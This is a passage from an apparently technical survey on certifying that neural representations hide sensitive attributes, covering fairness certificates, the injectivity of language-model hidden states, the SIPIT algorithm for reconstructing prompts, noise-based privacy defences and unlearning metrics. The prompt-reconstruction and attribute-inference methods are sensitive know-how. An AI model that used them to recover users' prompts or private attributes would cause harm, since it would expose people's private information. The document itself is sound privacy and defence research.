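The distance is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so no classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can exceed 65%. If the attacker guesses "woman" for z₂, they are right about 80% of the women and 50% of the men, which averages 65%. If the groups are equally common, these activations leak 0.096 bits, and Fano's inequality gives a looser accuracy limit of 68%.

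TV also limits the gap between the groups' shares of "yes" answers from any later yes-or-no classifier. This gap, called the demographic parity distance, is at most TV. As with mutual information, later layers can't raise the limit. In the earlier example of two groups with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the best classifier was right 74% of the time, so TV is about 0.48.

### Encoders with a known density

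The optimal attacker has to know how common each activation is in each group. With an ordinary network this is infeasible to calculate, because many inputs can lead to the same activation. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, use normalizing flows instead. These are invertible networks designed so that their effect on a probability density is easy to compute. If an encoder f turns x into z, then

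density of z = density of f⁻¹(z) × |det ∂f⁻¹(z)/∂z|.

The last factor measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around that point. For instance, an encoder that doubles a single number spreads the same probability over twice the range, which halves the density.

An attacker could reverse a single invertible encoder shared by all groups, so Balunović and colleagues train a separate one for each group. In their example, one group's points cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). Reversing the signs of both coordinates for every point in the second group gives the two groups the same distribution. The task is to tell whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign, and it remains easy because the reversal doesn't change the answer.

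Training minimises a weighted sum of the task loss and the KL divergences between the two encoded distributions. It uses KL divergences in place of TV because TV is not differentiable. After training, Balunović and colleagues estimate TV by running the optimal attacker on samples. By their formula, about 87,000 samples per group are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the vector's dimension.

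If every feature is categorical, the encoder needs no training. It ranks the possible inputs in each group by frequency and gives inputs of equal rank the same code. This produces the smallest distance of any one-to-one encoding and uses the same idea as the matching for perfect erasure functions.

### How far the density estimates can be trusted

The sampling calculation assumes known input densities. In practice, Balunović and colleagues estimate them from data, so the certificate applies to the estimated populations. If each group's estimated density is within η of the true one in total variation, the true distance between the groups is at most the estimated distance plus 2η. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that η is often impossible to compute, and suggest that a regulator could supervise the density estimates.

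They used five datasets and dropped many features to make the densities easier to estimate. Only three features remained in the law-school data and six in the data on crime in US communities. Dropping features lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1% on a set of health-insurance records, and by less than two percentage points on the other four datasets.

On Adult, a US census dataset, the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 while hiding their sex. Task accuracy was 84.4%. The certificate limited an attacker to 61.1% balanced accuracy, and a trained attacker reached 59.6%. Three encoders trained against adversaries had a task accuracy of about 86%, but attackers unlike those used in training could identify sex from their vectors 74.5% to 85.2% of the time.

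The trained attacker's result is consistent with the certificate but doesn't confirm it. The limit of 61.1% corresponds to a distance of 0.22. If both density estimates were off by 0.1, the true distance could be 0.42 and an attacker could reach 71%.

As in the chest X-ray study, hiding an attribute closely related to the task reduces accuracy. In the crime data, the task label was positive for 71% of communities in one racial category and 18% in the other. Lowering the estimated distance from 1.00 to 0.23 reduced task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

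### Encoders with finitely many cells

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids density estimation by allowing the encoder only k different outputs, called cells. The encoder is a decision tree, and everyone at the same leaf gets the same vector. Training favours splits that separate the task labels but leave the groups mixed. One tree in the paper had six leaves, one of which was for people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

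With k cells, the optimal attacker's balanced accuracy is

½ Σ max(P₀(zᵢ), P₁(zᵢ)) = Σ p(zᵢ) · max(qᵢ(0)/2q(0), qᵢ(1)/2q(1)).

Here p(zᵢ) is the share of people in cell i, qᵢ(c) is group c's share of that cell, and q(c) is its share of the whole population. All of these can be estimated by counting. The procedure finds an upper limit in three steps:

1. Use the training data to find a confidence interval for each group's share of the population. The chance of error is 0.5%.
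2. Use separate validation data to find an upper limit for the attacker's accuracy within each cell. The chance of error is 4% in total, divided equally among the cells so that all the limits hold at once.
3. Average the cells' limits over the people in the test data and add a margin for sampling error. The chance of error is 0.5%.

The result, S, is a 95% confidence upper limit on every attacker's balanced accuracy, and 2S − 1 is the corresponding limit on the demographic parity distance. The intervals in the first two steps are exact for counts, so the certificate doesn't depend on large-sample approximations or on the shape of the distributions.

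Suppose women and men are equally common and 4,000 validation records are spread evenly over the cells. In half of the cells, 60% of the records belong to women, and in the other half, 60% belong to men. If these were the true shares, the optimal attacker would be right 60% of the time and the largest possible gap would be 0.20.

| Cells | People per cell | Larger group | Error allowed per cell | Limit on balanced accuracy | Limit on gap |
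|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 600 | 1% | 64.0% | 0.28 |
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 0.1% | 75.4% | 0.51 |
| 400 | 10 | 6 | 0.01% | 97.7% | 0.95 |

The limit rises because each cell contains fewer people and more intervals have to hold at once. With 400 cells the certificate is nearly useless, although the observed shares haven't changed. The table treats the population shares as known. Estimating them from 100,000 training records would multiply the accuracy limits by about 1.009. The third step adds nothing here because every cell has the same limit. If the limits ranged from 55% to 75%, it would add about half a percentage point with 4,000 test records.

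### What the cell certificates achieved

Jovanović and colleagues used census data on income, with sex as the attribute, and the health-insurance records, with age over 60 as the attribute. The census training sets had about 166,000 people for California and 1.4 million for the United States, and the health training set had about 175,000. The best accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of a classifier trained on the original data.

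With one health encoder, the task classifier reached 79.3% accuracy, and its measured gap between the age groups was 26.2 percentage points. The certified limit on the gap was 39.1 points, so no attacker should be able to identify the age group with more than 69.6% balanced accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half of them designed to make the gap as large as possible, and all 24 stayed below the limit.

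Another test varied the number of cells. These are the results for the settings that put the most weight on accuracy.

| Most cells allowed | Task accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 79.9% | 0.074 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

Using more cells improved accuracy and made the task classifier fairer, but the certificate more than doubled. Some of that increase is statistical uncertainty, as in the worked case, but some may be real, because a classifier trained for the task doesn't use all the information an attacker could.

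These certificates assume an attacker who knows nothing else about the person. An attacker who knows a patient's diagnosis may learn more from the vector, even if the vector and the attribute are perfectly independent, as He and colleagues point out. Jovanović and colleagues can cover an attacker who knows the task label by computing a separate certificate for each label, but this leaves fewer records for each certificate.

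### Why the encoder has to be restricted

Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that no useful certificate is possible for continuous distributions without a restriction on the encoder or an assumption about the data. Any procedure that gives a valid 95% upper limit on TV for all distributions must return the trivial limit of 1 at least 95% of the time when the distributions are continuous. This holds even if the two groups have the same distribution, each vector has only one number and the sample is very large.

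This is because samples from continuous distributions never repeat. However many we draw, the two groups might occupy separate sets of points that alternate on a very fine scale, and the attacker might know which points belong to which group.

Cells solve this problem because many people share each one, but the number of cells has to stay small. Hore and Barber cite earlier results showing that the number of samples needed to distinguish a distance of zero from a fixed positive distance grows at least in proportion to K^(2/3), where K is the number of cells. An encoder that recorded only "high" or "low" for each of 50 numbers would have about 10¹⁵ cells, so the test would need at least about ten billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

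Even a valid certificate applies only to the population the data came from. If the cell frequencies in each group later shift by 0.05 in total variation, a certified gap of 0.39 could rise to 0.49. Jovanović and colleagues trained an encoder on 2015 census data and saw somewhat worse results when they tested it on people from 2016. The producer can compute a new certificate for the same encoder, but this requires a new sample with known attributes.

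### Language-model activations

A language model's activation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many for reliable density estimates. Normalizing flows also require each input's group label, which is usually unavailable when a model processes arbitrary text.

Jovanović and colleagues tried clustering on the California census data, with up to 500 clusters. Both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than with decision trees, because the clustering ignored the attribute. If a model's activations were sorted into 500 clusters and certified in this way, its later layers would also receive less than 9 bits about each activation and lose almost everything else in it.

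In language models, neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent samples, so a million tokens from a hundred documents provide much less evidence than a million documents would. A certificate for one token's vector also doesn't cover an attacker who combines vectors from several tokens.

### Attempts to relax the limits

No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to overcome these problems for full language-model activations. Some recent methods relax one of the restrictions, but each adds an assumption or has another serious limitation.

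*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works with any neural encoder and lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap. The method trains an attacker on the encoder's vectors, then measures the gap the attacker achieves on held-out data. It releases the encoder if the upper confidence limit on that gap is below the user's threshold, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. On three datasets, with vectors of 50 or 100 numbers, the gap stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs, as intended. The decision-tree certificates were often several times larger than the threshold.

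However, the proof assumes that the trained attacker is optimal. The confidence limit accounts for an unlucky held-out sample but not for a better attacker. An encoder that mixes the groups finely without making them overlap could pass the test, and Hore and Barber's theorem implies that no amount of data can rule this out without further assumptions. The decision-tree certificates are looser partly because they do cover better attackers. Luo and colleagues also leave shifts in the population to future work. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) gives a different guarantee that covers replacements for a network's final layers, but it depends on assumptions and on error terms that vanish only as the sample grows.

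Hore and Barber's solution is to add random noise to the vectors and bound the distance between the noisy distributions. They call this distance blurred total variation. Their upper limit is the distance computed from the noisy samples plus a margin, which is 0.017 for 10,000 people per group at 95% confidence. The limit holds for any distributions. If a company adds fresh noise of this kind to each vector before releasing it, the limit applies to every classifier that reads the released vector.

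The number of dimensions is again the difficulty, because samples in a high-dimensional space lie so far apart that moderate noise doesn't make them overlap, and the limit stays close to 1. For vectors of length at most 1, very strong noise, with a standard deviation of 8 in every coordinate, guarantees a distance of at most 0.1, but it would obscure nearly all the useful information. The problem is smaller if the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, because the limit then depends mainly on the subspace's dimension. Hore and Barber tested this only on simulated data with 20 dimensions.

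PAC privacy also gives guarantees against every attack, by limiting the mutual information between a secret and what a system releases. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the noise needed depends on how much the output varies in each direction, not on the number of dimensions. But in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026), the secret is the training data, so the guarantee doesn't limit what an activation reveals about the current input. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, proves that limits on identifying people or detecting training records don't imply any limit on attribute leakage.

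Covering every classifier may also be too strict a goal. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) removed gender from the vectors that face-recognition systems store for each person. They tested four kinds of attacker, trained on other people's vectors, and the best identified gender with at most 52.5% balanced accuracy. The system still recognised 82.4% of matching pairs of photographs, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

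If the vectors identified people perfectly, no certificate against every classifier could confirm a figure as low as 52.5%. Each person's vector would determine their gender, and one possible classifier looks up the gender in a list of everybody's vectors and genders. Öztürk and colleagues exclude this classifier by testing only on people whose vectors the attacker has never seen. The same problem arises for a language model's activation if the activation determines the input text and the text reveals the attribute.

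## Recovering prompts from hidden states, and noise as a defence

A language model's activation usually determines the input text. The activation of one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In a decoder-only model, the kind behind most chatbots, each token's state depends on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's state depends on the whole prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost certainly lead to different last-token states, a property called injectivity.

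### The injectivity theorem

The theorem has four conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around each point. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU has a corner at zero and does not.
- Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
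- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, no two prompts have the same last-token state after training.

A toy network with a single weight w shows why. Suppose its state is w² for one prompt and 3w for another. The two states are equal only if w is 0 or 3, and a random w has zero probability of being either. In a real network, the squared distance between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area.

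To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. Otherwise, one attention head can copy information from the first token that differs. The number of prompt pairs is finite, so their collision sets together still have no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that training a real network by gradient descent keeps the probability of reaching weights where two prompts collide at zero. If the toy network's loss is ½(w − 3)², a step of size 0.1 keeps different starting weights apart, and the probability of landing on 3, where the two prompts collide, stays zero. A step of size 1 would move every starting weight to exactly 3. In a real network, a step can be reversed locally except on a set of weights with no volume, so it can't squeeze a region with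 volume into a set without any. The same argument covers training on small batches.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the states at every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. Gradient clipping and low-precision updates remain outside the proof, although both are common in practice. It is also possible to create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two words the same embedding.

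### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models, using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collision at any layer. They found none in further models either. The table shows the smallest distance between any two last-token states for four models. The threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

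| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Randomly chosen texts usually differ in many words, so this is a fairly easy test. A harder test took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and appended every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, so a search can cover only a tiny share of them.

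### What rounding changes

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. A last-token state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some of these prompts must produce the same state. The argument doesn't apply to someone who sees the states of all the tokens, because the number of possible combinations of states then grows with the length of the prompt.

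Coarser rounding causes collisions even among ordinary texts. Von Strauss computed the hidden states of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and then rounded them. Rounding to 8 bits per number produced no collisions in the sample, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead, because the network still computed its states with finer precision.

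### From hidden states back to text

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It recovers the tokens from left to right, trying candidates for each one until the model reproduces the observed state. The attacker needs the model's weights and the state of every token at one layer.

The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the limit is about a million trials. On GPT-2 Small, the algorithm recovered all 100 prompts of this length exactly, in 28 seconds on average. On Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it took about nine minutes for a 10-token prompt, also without errors.

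An attacker who has only the last token's state can't check one token at a time. Trying every 20-token prompt would take about 10⁹⁴ attempts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) tested an alternative that searches continuously among possible embeddings and picks an actual token only at the end. It also needs the model's weights and every token's hidden state. On 10-token prompts for GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% exactly with the standard settings and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidates per token. It was less effective than SIPIT, which recovered all 100 prompts in the comparison and was at least 27 times as fast.

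Most reconstruction errors in the study involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. The method recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly, and these are often the sensitive part of a prompt. An attacker can also tell when a reconstruction has failed, because a wrong token does not reproduce the observed states.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from hidden states to a model's output distribution, the full list of next-token probabilities. This list also identifies the prompt, under the same assumptions about exact numbers. In principle, a customer therefore has enough information to identify a hidden system prompt if they see every probability, but not if they see only one generated word.

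Hu and colleagues used this result to justify searching generated data for hidden prompts. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it write number sequences, then searched for the system prompt that best explained the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal, though its wording differed from the original.

### What this means for removal

If the prompt reveals a person's gender, an unedited hidden state reveals it too, at least to someone with unlimited computing power. An invertible edit doesn't change this. To stop every attacker, an eraser must either give many different prompts the same state or add enough randomness that their states overlap.

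For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE deletes one direction from the hidden state. Two prompts therefore get the same edited state only if their original states differed exactly along that direction, which would be a rare coincidence for vectors of thousands of numbers. The edited state almost certainly still identifies the prompt, even though no linear classifier can detect the concept in it.

Being able to recover a prompt from a network's hidden states is no evidence that the network was trained on that prompt. Under the theorem, a reference network retrained without the forget set is also injective, so its hidden states for a text in that set identify the text just as well.

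Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't cover hidden states, and they say companies should protect stored states as carefully as prompts.

### Why mutual information stops being useful

Injectivity also makes mutual information a poor measure of what a deterministic network has removed. If the input X has finitely many values and each produces a different activation T, then knowing T removes all uncertainty about X, and

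I(X;T) = H(X).

This value is the same at every layer and doesn't depend on the weights. Unlearning can't lower it unless inputs begin to collide.

For continuous inputs the mutual information is infinite. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and a unit computes tanh(X). Each extra decimal place of the output gives about 3.3 more bits of information about X, without limit. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that both results hold for almost all weights in networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) says that ReLU units behave somewhat differently but cause other difficulties.

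Earlier studies had nevertheless reported that mutual information fell during training, but they had sorted each unit's output into bins before estimating it. One such experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true mutual information was always 8.3 nats. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimates approached this value as the bins got smaller. The apparent fall came from activations of the same class moving closer together. A similar fall after unlearning would show that some activations had become harder to tell apart at that bin size, not that the information had gone.

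Goldfeld and colleagues made the measurement meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit. Nearby activations then overlap, and the mutual information is finite and depends on the weights. A network that recognised handwritten digits made 50 errors without noise, 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

Mutual information is still difficult to estimate because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units. An upper bound on it is easier to calculate.

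### The Gaussian-channel bound

SIPIT provably still recovers the prompt if noise moves each state by less than half the distance to the nearest wrong candidate. Much larger random noise can also fail to protect the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest prompts in the sample had last-layer states 0.62 apart. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 4,096 coordinates has a total length of about 6.4, ten times that distance. But an attacker choosing between these two prompts only needs to measure the noisy state's position along the line between their states, where the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.1, and would be wrong about once in a thousand tries.

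To find out how much noise is enough, let one coordinate of an activation have variance P, and let Z be its value after adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average KL divergence from the distribution of Z for a given X to its overall distribution. As in the bound for scrubbed weights, replacing the overall distribution with any other fixed one can only raise this average. A Gaussian with the same mean and a variance of P + σ² is a convenient choice. The formula for the divergence between two Gaussians then gives

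½ [P/(P + σ²) + σ²/(P + σ²) − log(σ²/(P + σ²)) − 1] = ½ log(1 + P/σ²).

The first two terms add up to 1 and cancel the last. With d coordinates and independent noise in each, the divergences add up:

I(X;Z) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits.

This is the capacity of a Gaussian channel, which limits how much a noisy radio link can transmit. The bound holds for any distribution of activations with these variances, and it is exact if the coordinates are independent and Gaussian.

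Take 4,096 independent coordinates and noise with 100 times the variance of the signal. Each coordinate can carry only 0.007 bits, but together they can carry

2,048 × log₂(1.01) = 29.4 bits.

A token from a 50,000-word vocabulary carries 15.6 bits, so the noisy state can still reveal almost two tokens' worth of information.

Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers the bound. One can rotate the axes so that the activations are uncorrelated along the new ones, and noise that is equal in all directions looks the same after the rotation. If λᵢ is the signal's variance along new axis i, the bound becomes

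I(X;Z) ≤ ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/σ²).

The total variance and the noise in the table are the same as before, but concentrating the variance in fewer directions reduces the sum because the logarithm rises more slowly as its argument grows.

| Directions that share the variance equally | Bound (bits) | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 29.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 24.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

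Even the noise in the last row doesn't guarantee that a yes-or-no attribute is hidden. Suppose the attribute shifts all 4,096 coordinates up or down together by one standard deviation, and nothing else affects them before the noise is added. The noise in each coordinate is ten times the shift, but an attacker who averages the coordinates reduces the noise to 0.16 times the shift and is almost never wrong. With independent coordinates, reducing the bound to 0.1 bit would require noise with about 29,500 times the signal's variance.

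The bound also applies to only one release of one state. If a company releases the same state 100 times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the copies, and the limit rises from 29 to 2,048 bits. If the company releases the states of all the tokens, each state may carry 29 bits, more than the 15.6 bits in a token, so the bound no longer rules out recovery of the full prompt.

### Differential privacy for hidden states

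The Gaussian-channel bound is an average over prompts, so an unusual prompt may leak more. Differential privacy gives a guarantee for every prompt. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) applies it to hidden states, so that ε and δ limit how much the probability of any set of noisy states can differ between two texts.

The user runs the first part of the network on their own device, scales the result to a fixed length C, adds Gaussian noise and sends it to the company, which runs the rest. Two vectors of length C are at most 2C apart, so the noise only has to hide differences up to that size. When Du and colleagues add noise to the first attention block, they remove a skip connection that would otherwise carry the original activation past the noise.

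The table shows BERT's accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, with noise added to the final vector for each text and δ = 10⁻⁵. The second column gives the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on two equally common groups of texts if the noise is as large as the guarantee requires. This limit follows from the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose means are 2C apart.

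| ε | Limit for any classifier | Full reviews (IMDb) | Single sentences (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3% | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 70.9% | 77.4% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| No noise | 100% | 83.8% | 91.8% |

All the reported accuracies with noise are above the limit, which suggests that the experiments used too little noise. For ε = 8 and vectors of length 1, the paper's method requires a noise variance of about 1.4, but the reported variance is about 0.6, which would make the true ε about 14.

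Whether a review is positive is itself a yes-or-no attribute of the text. Noise that stops every classifier from predicting any such attribute with more than 80% accuracy therefore also stops the company's own classifier from exceeding 80%. To avoid this, a defence has to target specific information for removal, as concept erasure does.

Du and colleagues also tried to recover words from noisy input embeddings, the vectors that enter BERT's first layer. The attacks recovered every word when the embeddings had no noise. Adding noise to the embeddings reduced the success rate to between 12% and 25%, depending on the dataset and the attack. Adding noise to the gradients during training, a common way to protect training data, left the success rate at 99.8% or higher.

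But noise in the input embeddings also made the model almost useless. At the same nominal privacy level, accuracy was 50% on full reviews, no better than guessing, and 62.8% on single sentences. Adding the noise to the final vector instead gave 82.7% and 90.6%, but users then have to run nearly the whole network themselves.

### Limits on reconstruction error

Fisher information measures how strongly a noisy output responds to small changes in the input. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) uses it to guarantee a minimum squared error for any attacker who tries to reconstruct an input from its encoding.

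For example, suppose an input is normally distributed with variance 1 and the noise has variance 100. The Fisher information is then 1/100, so an attacker who knows nothing about the input's distribution and makes unbiased guesses has a squared error of at least 100, while one who knows the distribution can get a squared error of 1 by always guessing the average. The best possible attack has an error of 1/(1 + 1/100) = 0.99. A useful bound must therefore account for what the attacker already knows.

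*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) adds a term for directions of the input that don't affect the encoding, since no attack can recover the input along them. The term is zero if every direction affects the encoding.

A large reconstruction error doesn't protect an attribute. Suppose a yes-or-no attribute accounts for 5% of the variance in each of 4,096 coordinates, the rest of the signal is independent, and the noise has 100 times the signal's variance. By averaging the coordinates, an attacker can guess the attribute correctly 92% of the time. Yet the best reconstruction of the signal has a squared error only about 5% lower than that of always guessing the average. Text is also hard to protect because tokens are discrete. An attacker can round an imperfect estimate of an embedding to the nearest token and may recover the word exactly.

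### PAC privacy

PAC privacy also limits mutual information, so for Gaussian noise its guarantee has the same form as the Gaussian-channel bound. It assumes that the secrets come from a known distribution, and its noise doesn't have to hide the difference between the two most different texts. It therefore usually needs less noise than differential privacy, but it may protect rare texts less well.

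The noise can also vary by direction. When the noise is large, the bound is close to ½ Σ λᵢ/σᵢ² nats. For a given limit on information, the total noise variance is smallest when the variance in each direction is proportional to the signal's standard deviation in that direction. Suppose the signal has variances of 100 and 1 in two directions and the limit is 0.1 nats. Equal noise needs a variance of 505 in each direction, or 1,010 in total. Noise with variances of 550 and 55 meets the same limit with a total of 605.

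The three kinds of guarantee limit different things.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Which inputs it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-channel bound and PAC privacy | Information about the input, in bits | An average over a known distribution | Large leaks from rare inputs |
| Differential privacy | How well an attacker can tell two inputs apart | Every pair of inputs | Repeated releases, unless the calculation includes them |
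| Fisher information | Reconstruction error | Usually an average | Attributes spread over many coordinates |

The accuracy loss for current language models is less clear. Du and colleagues used BERT, which is far smaller than today's leading models. The 2026 work on private prediction with PAC privacy protects training data, not prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski suggested adding noise to the hidden states of GPT-style models but didn't test any defence.

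## Testing hidden layers after unlearning

A company that has unlearned some training data usually checks the network's outputs, such as whether the network still recognises the forgotten images and whether membership inference still flags them. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* that such tests are weak evidence of unlearning. They built a network that does well on them although its hidden layers are exactly the same as before unlearning.

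### Changing only the last layer

Their control is called head distillation. The head is the part of a classifier that turns features into class scores, and the encoder is everything before it. In the main test, the task was to forget one CIFAR-10 class, and the head of the ResNet-18 network was a single linear layer. The method has two steps:

1. Take the original network's scores for each training image and replace the forgotten class's score with minus infinity. The softmax then gives that class a probability of zero and divides the rest among the other nine.
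2. Freeze the encoder and train the head to reproduce these probabilities.

This method took 6.2 seconds and was about 30 to 60 times faster than five established unlearning methods. The new network misclassified every image of the forgotten class, as a retrained network does. Of the six methods, this one came closest to the retrained network on membership inference and second closest on output probabilities. But the activations entering the head were exactly the same as before unlearning.

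Jeon and colleagues then tested how easily someone with the encoder could restore the class. They gave each unlearned network a new head with random weights, froze the encoder and trained the head on 2% of the original training data (about 1,000 images, roughly 100 of them from the forgotten class). The new head recognised at most 41% of test images from that class with the retrained encoder, but more than 82% with the encoders from three unlearning methods.

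The attacker needs labelled examples of the forgotten class to train a new head that recognises it. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses a weaker test, in which the new head is trained only on retained classes. That head is never trained to predict the forgotten class, so a recognition rate of 0% is little evidence that the encoder has lost information about it.

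### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues estimate how much information about a label Y remains in each layer's activations, where Y is 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for the rest. They freeze the network up to the layer being tested, give the later layers random weights and train them to match each activation with its label. The training objective, InfoNCE, scores how well an activation fits its own label compared with the labels of other images in the batch. The average score is a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and Y.

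The Information Difference Index, or IDI, compares three networks:

IDI = Σ [I(Zᵤ;Y) − I(Zᵣ;Y)] / Σ [I(Zₒ;Y) − I(Zᵣ;Y)].

Zᵤ, Zᵣ and Zₒ are the activations of the unlearned, retrained and original networks at the same layer, and the sums run over layers. In practice, Jeon and colleagues use only the last two or three blocks, because the original and retrained networks hardly differ in earlier blocks. An IDI of 1 means the unlearned network reveals as much as the original, 0 means it reveals as much as the retrained one, and a negative value means it reveals less than the retrained one.

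For example, suppose the original network has 0.45 bits of information at each of two layers and the retrained one has 0.35 and 0.25. An unlearned network with 0.40 and 0.35 bits has an IDI of (0.05 + 0.10)/(0.10 + 0.20) = 0.5. One with 0.40 and 0.20 bits has an IDI of zero because its differences from the retrained network, 0.05 and −0.05, cancel, even though its first layer still contains more information than the retrained network's.

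The table shows scores from the October 2024 version of the study. The CIFAR-10 task was to forget one class, and the ImageNet task was to forget five.

| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet | Test accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.671 | 0.102 | 76.2% |
| Negative gradient | 0.334 | 0.328 | 71.5% |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 | 75.2% |
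| SALUN (random labels, selected weights only) | 0.936 | 0.343 | 75.5% |
| SCRUB (distillation) | −0.056 | 0.517 | 76.5% |
| Retraining the last ten layers | −0.349 | −0.051 | 65.8% |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 | 76.2% |

Head distillation has an IDI of exactly 1 because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Output tests also missed other failures. On ImageNet, after a method fine-tuned only the last five layers, 10.2% of the forgotten images looked like training data, close to the retrained network's 9.4%, but the method's IDI was 0.701.

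A low score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low score on another, as the results for SCRUB show. A low score can also come from general damage to the network. Retraining the last ten layers gave a negative IDI on ImageNet but lowered test accuracy by ten percentage points. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues introduced together with the index, did well in both respects. It first pulls retained images of the same class into tight clusters, which forces the forgotten images into clusters that belong to other classes. It then trains the whole network on the retain set. Because COLA is designed to change the features that the index measures, it should do well on the index. The independent evidence comes from the new-head test, where COLA's accuracy was also close to the retrained network's.

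### What a retrained network still recognises

The retrained reference is essential because a network can represent a class it has never seen. For example, features learned from cats and horses also help to describe dogs. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that a linear probe still recognised many images of the forgotten class in a network trained only on the retain set. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was 98.2% for the original network and 45.1% for the retrained one. An audit that treated every correct answer as leakage would therefore fail the retrained network, which had never seen the data. But several unlearning methods reduced output accuracy to zero while leaving probe accuracy well above the retrained network's, which suggests incomplete removal.

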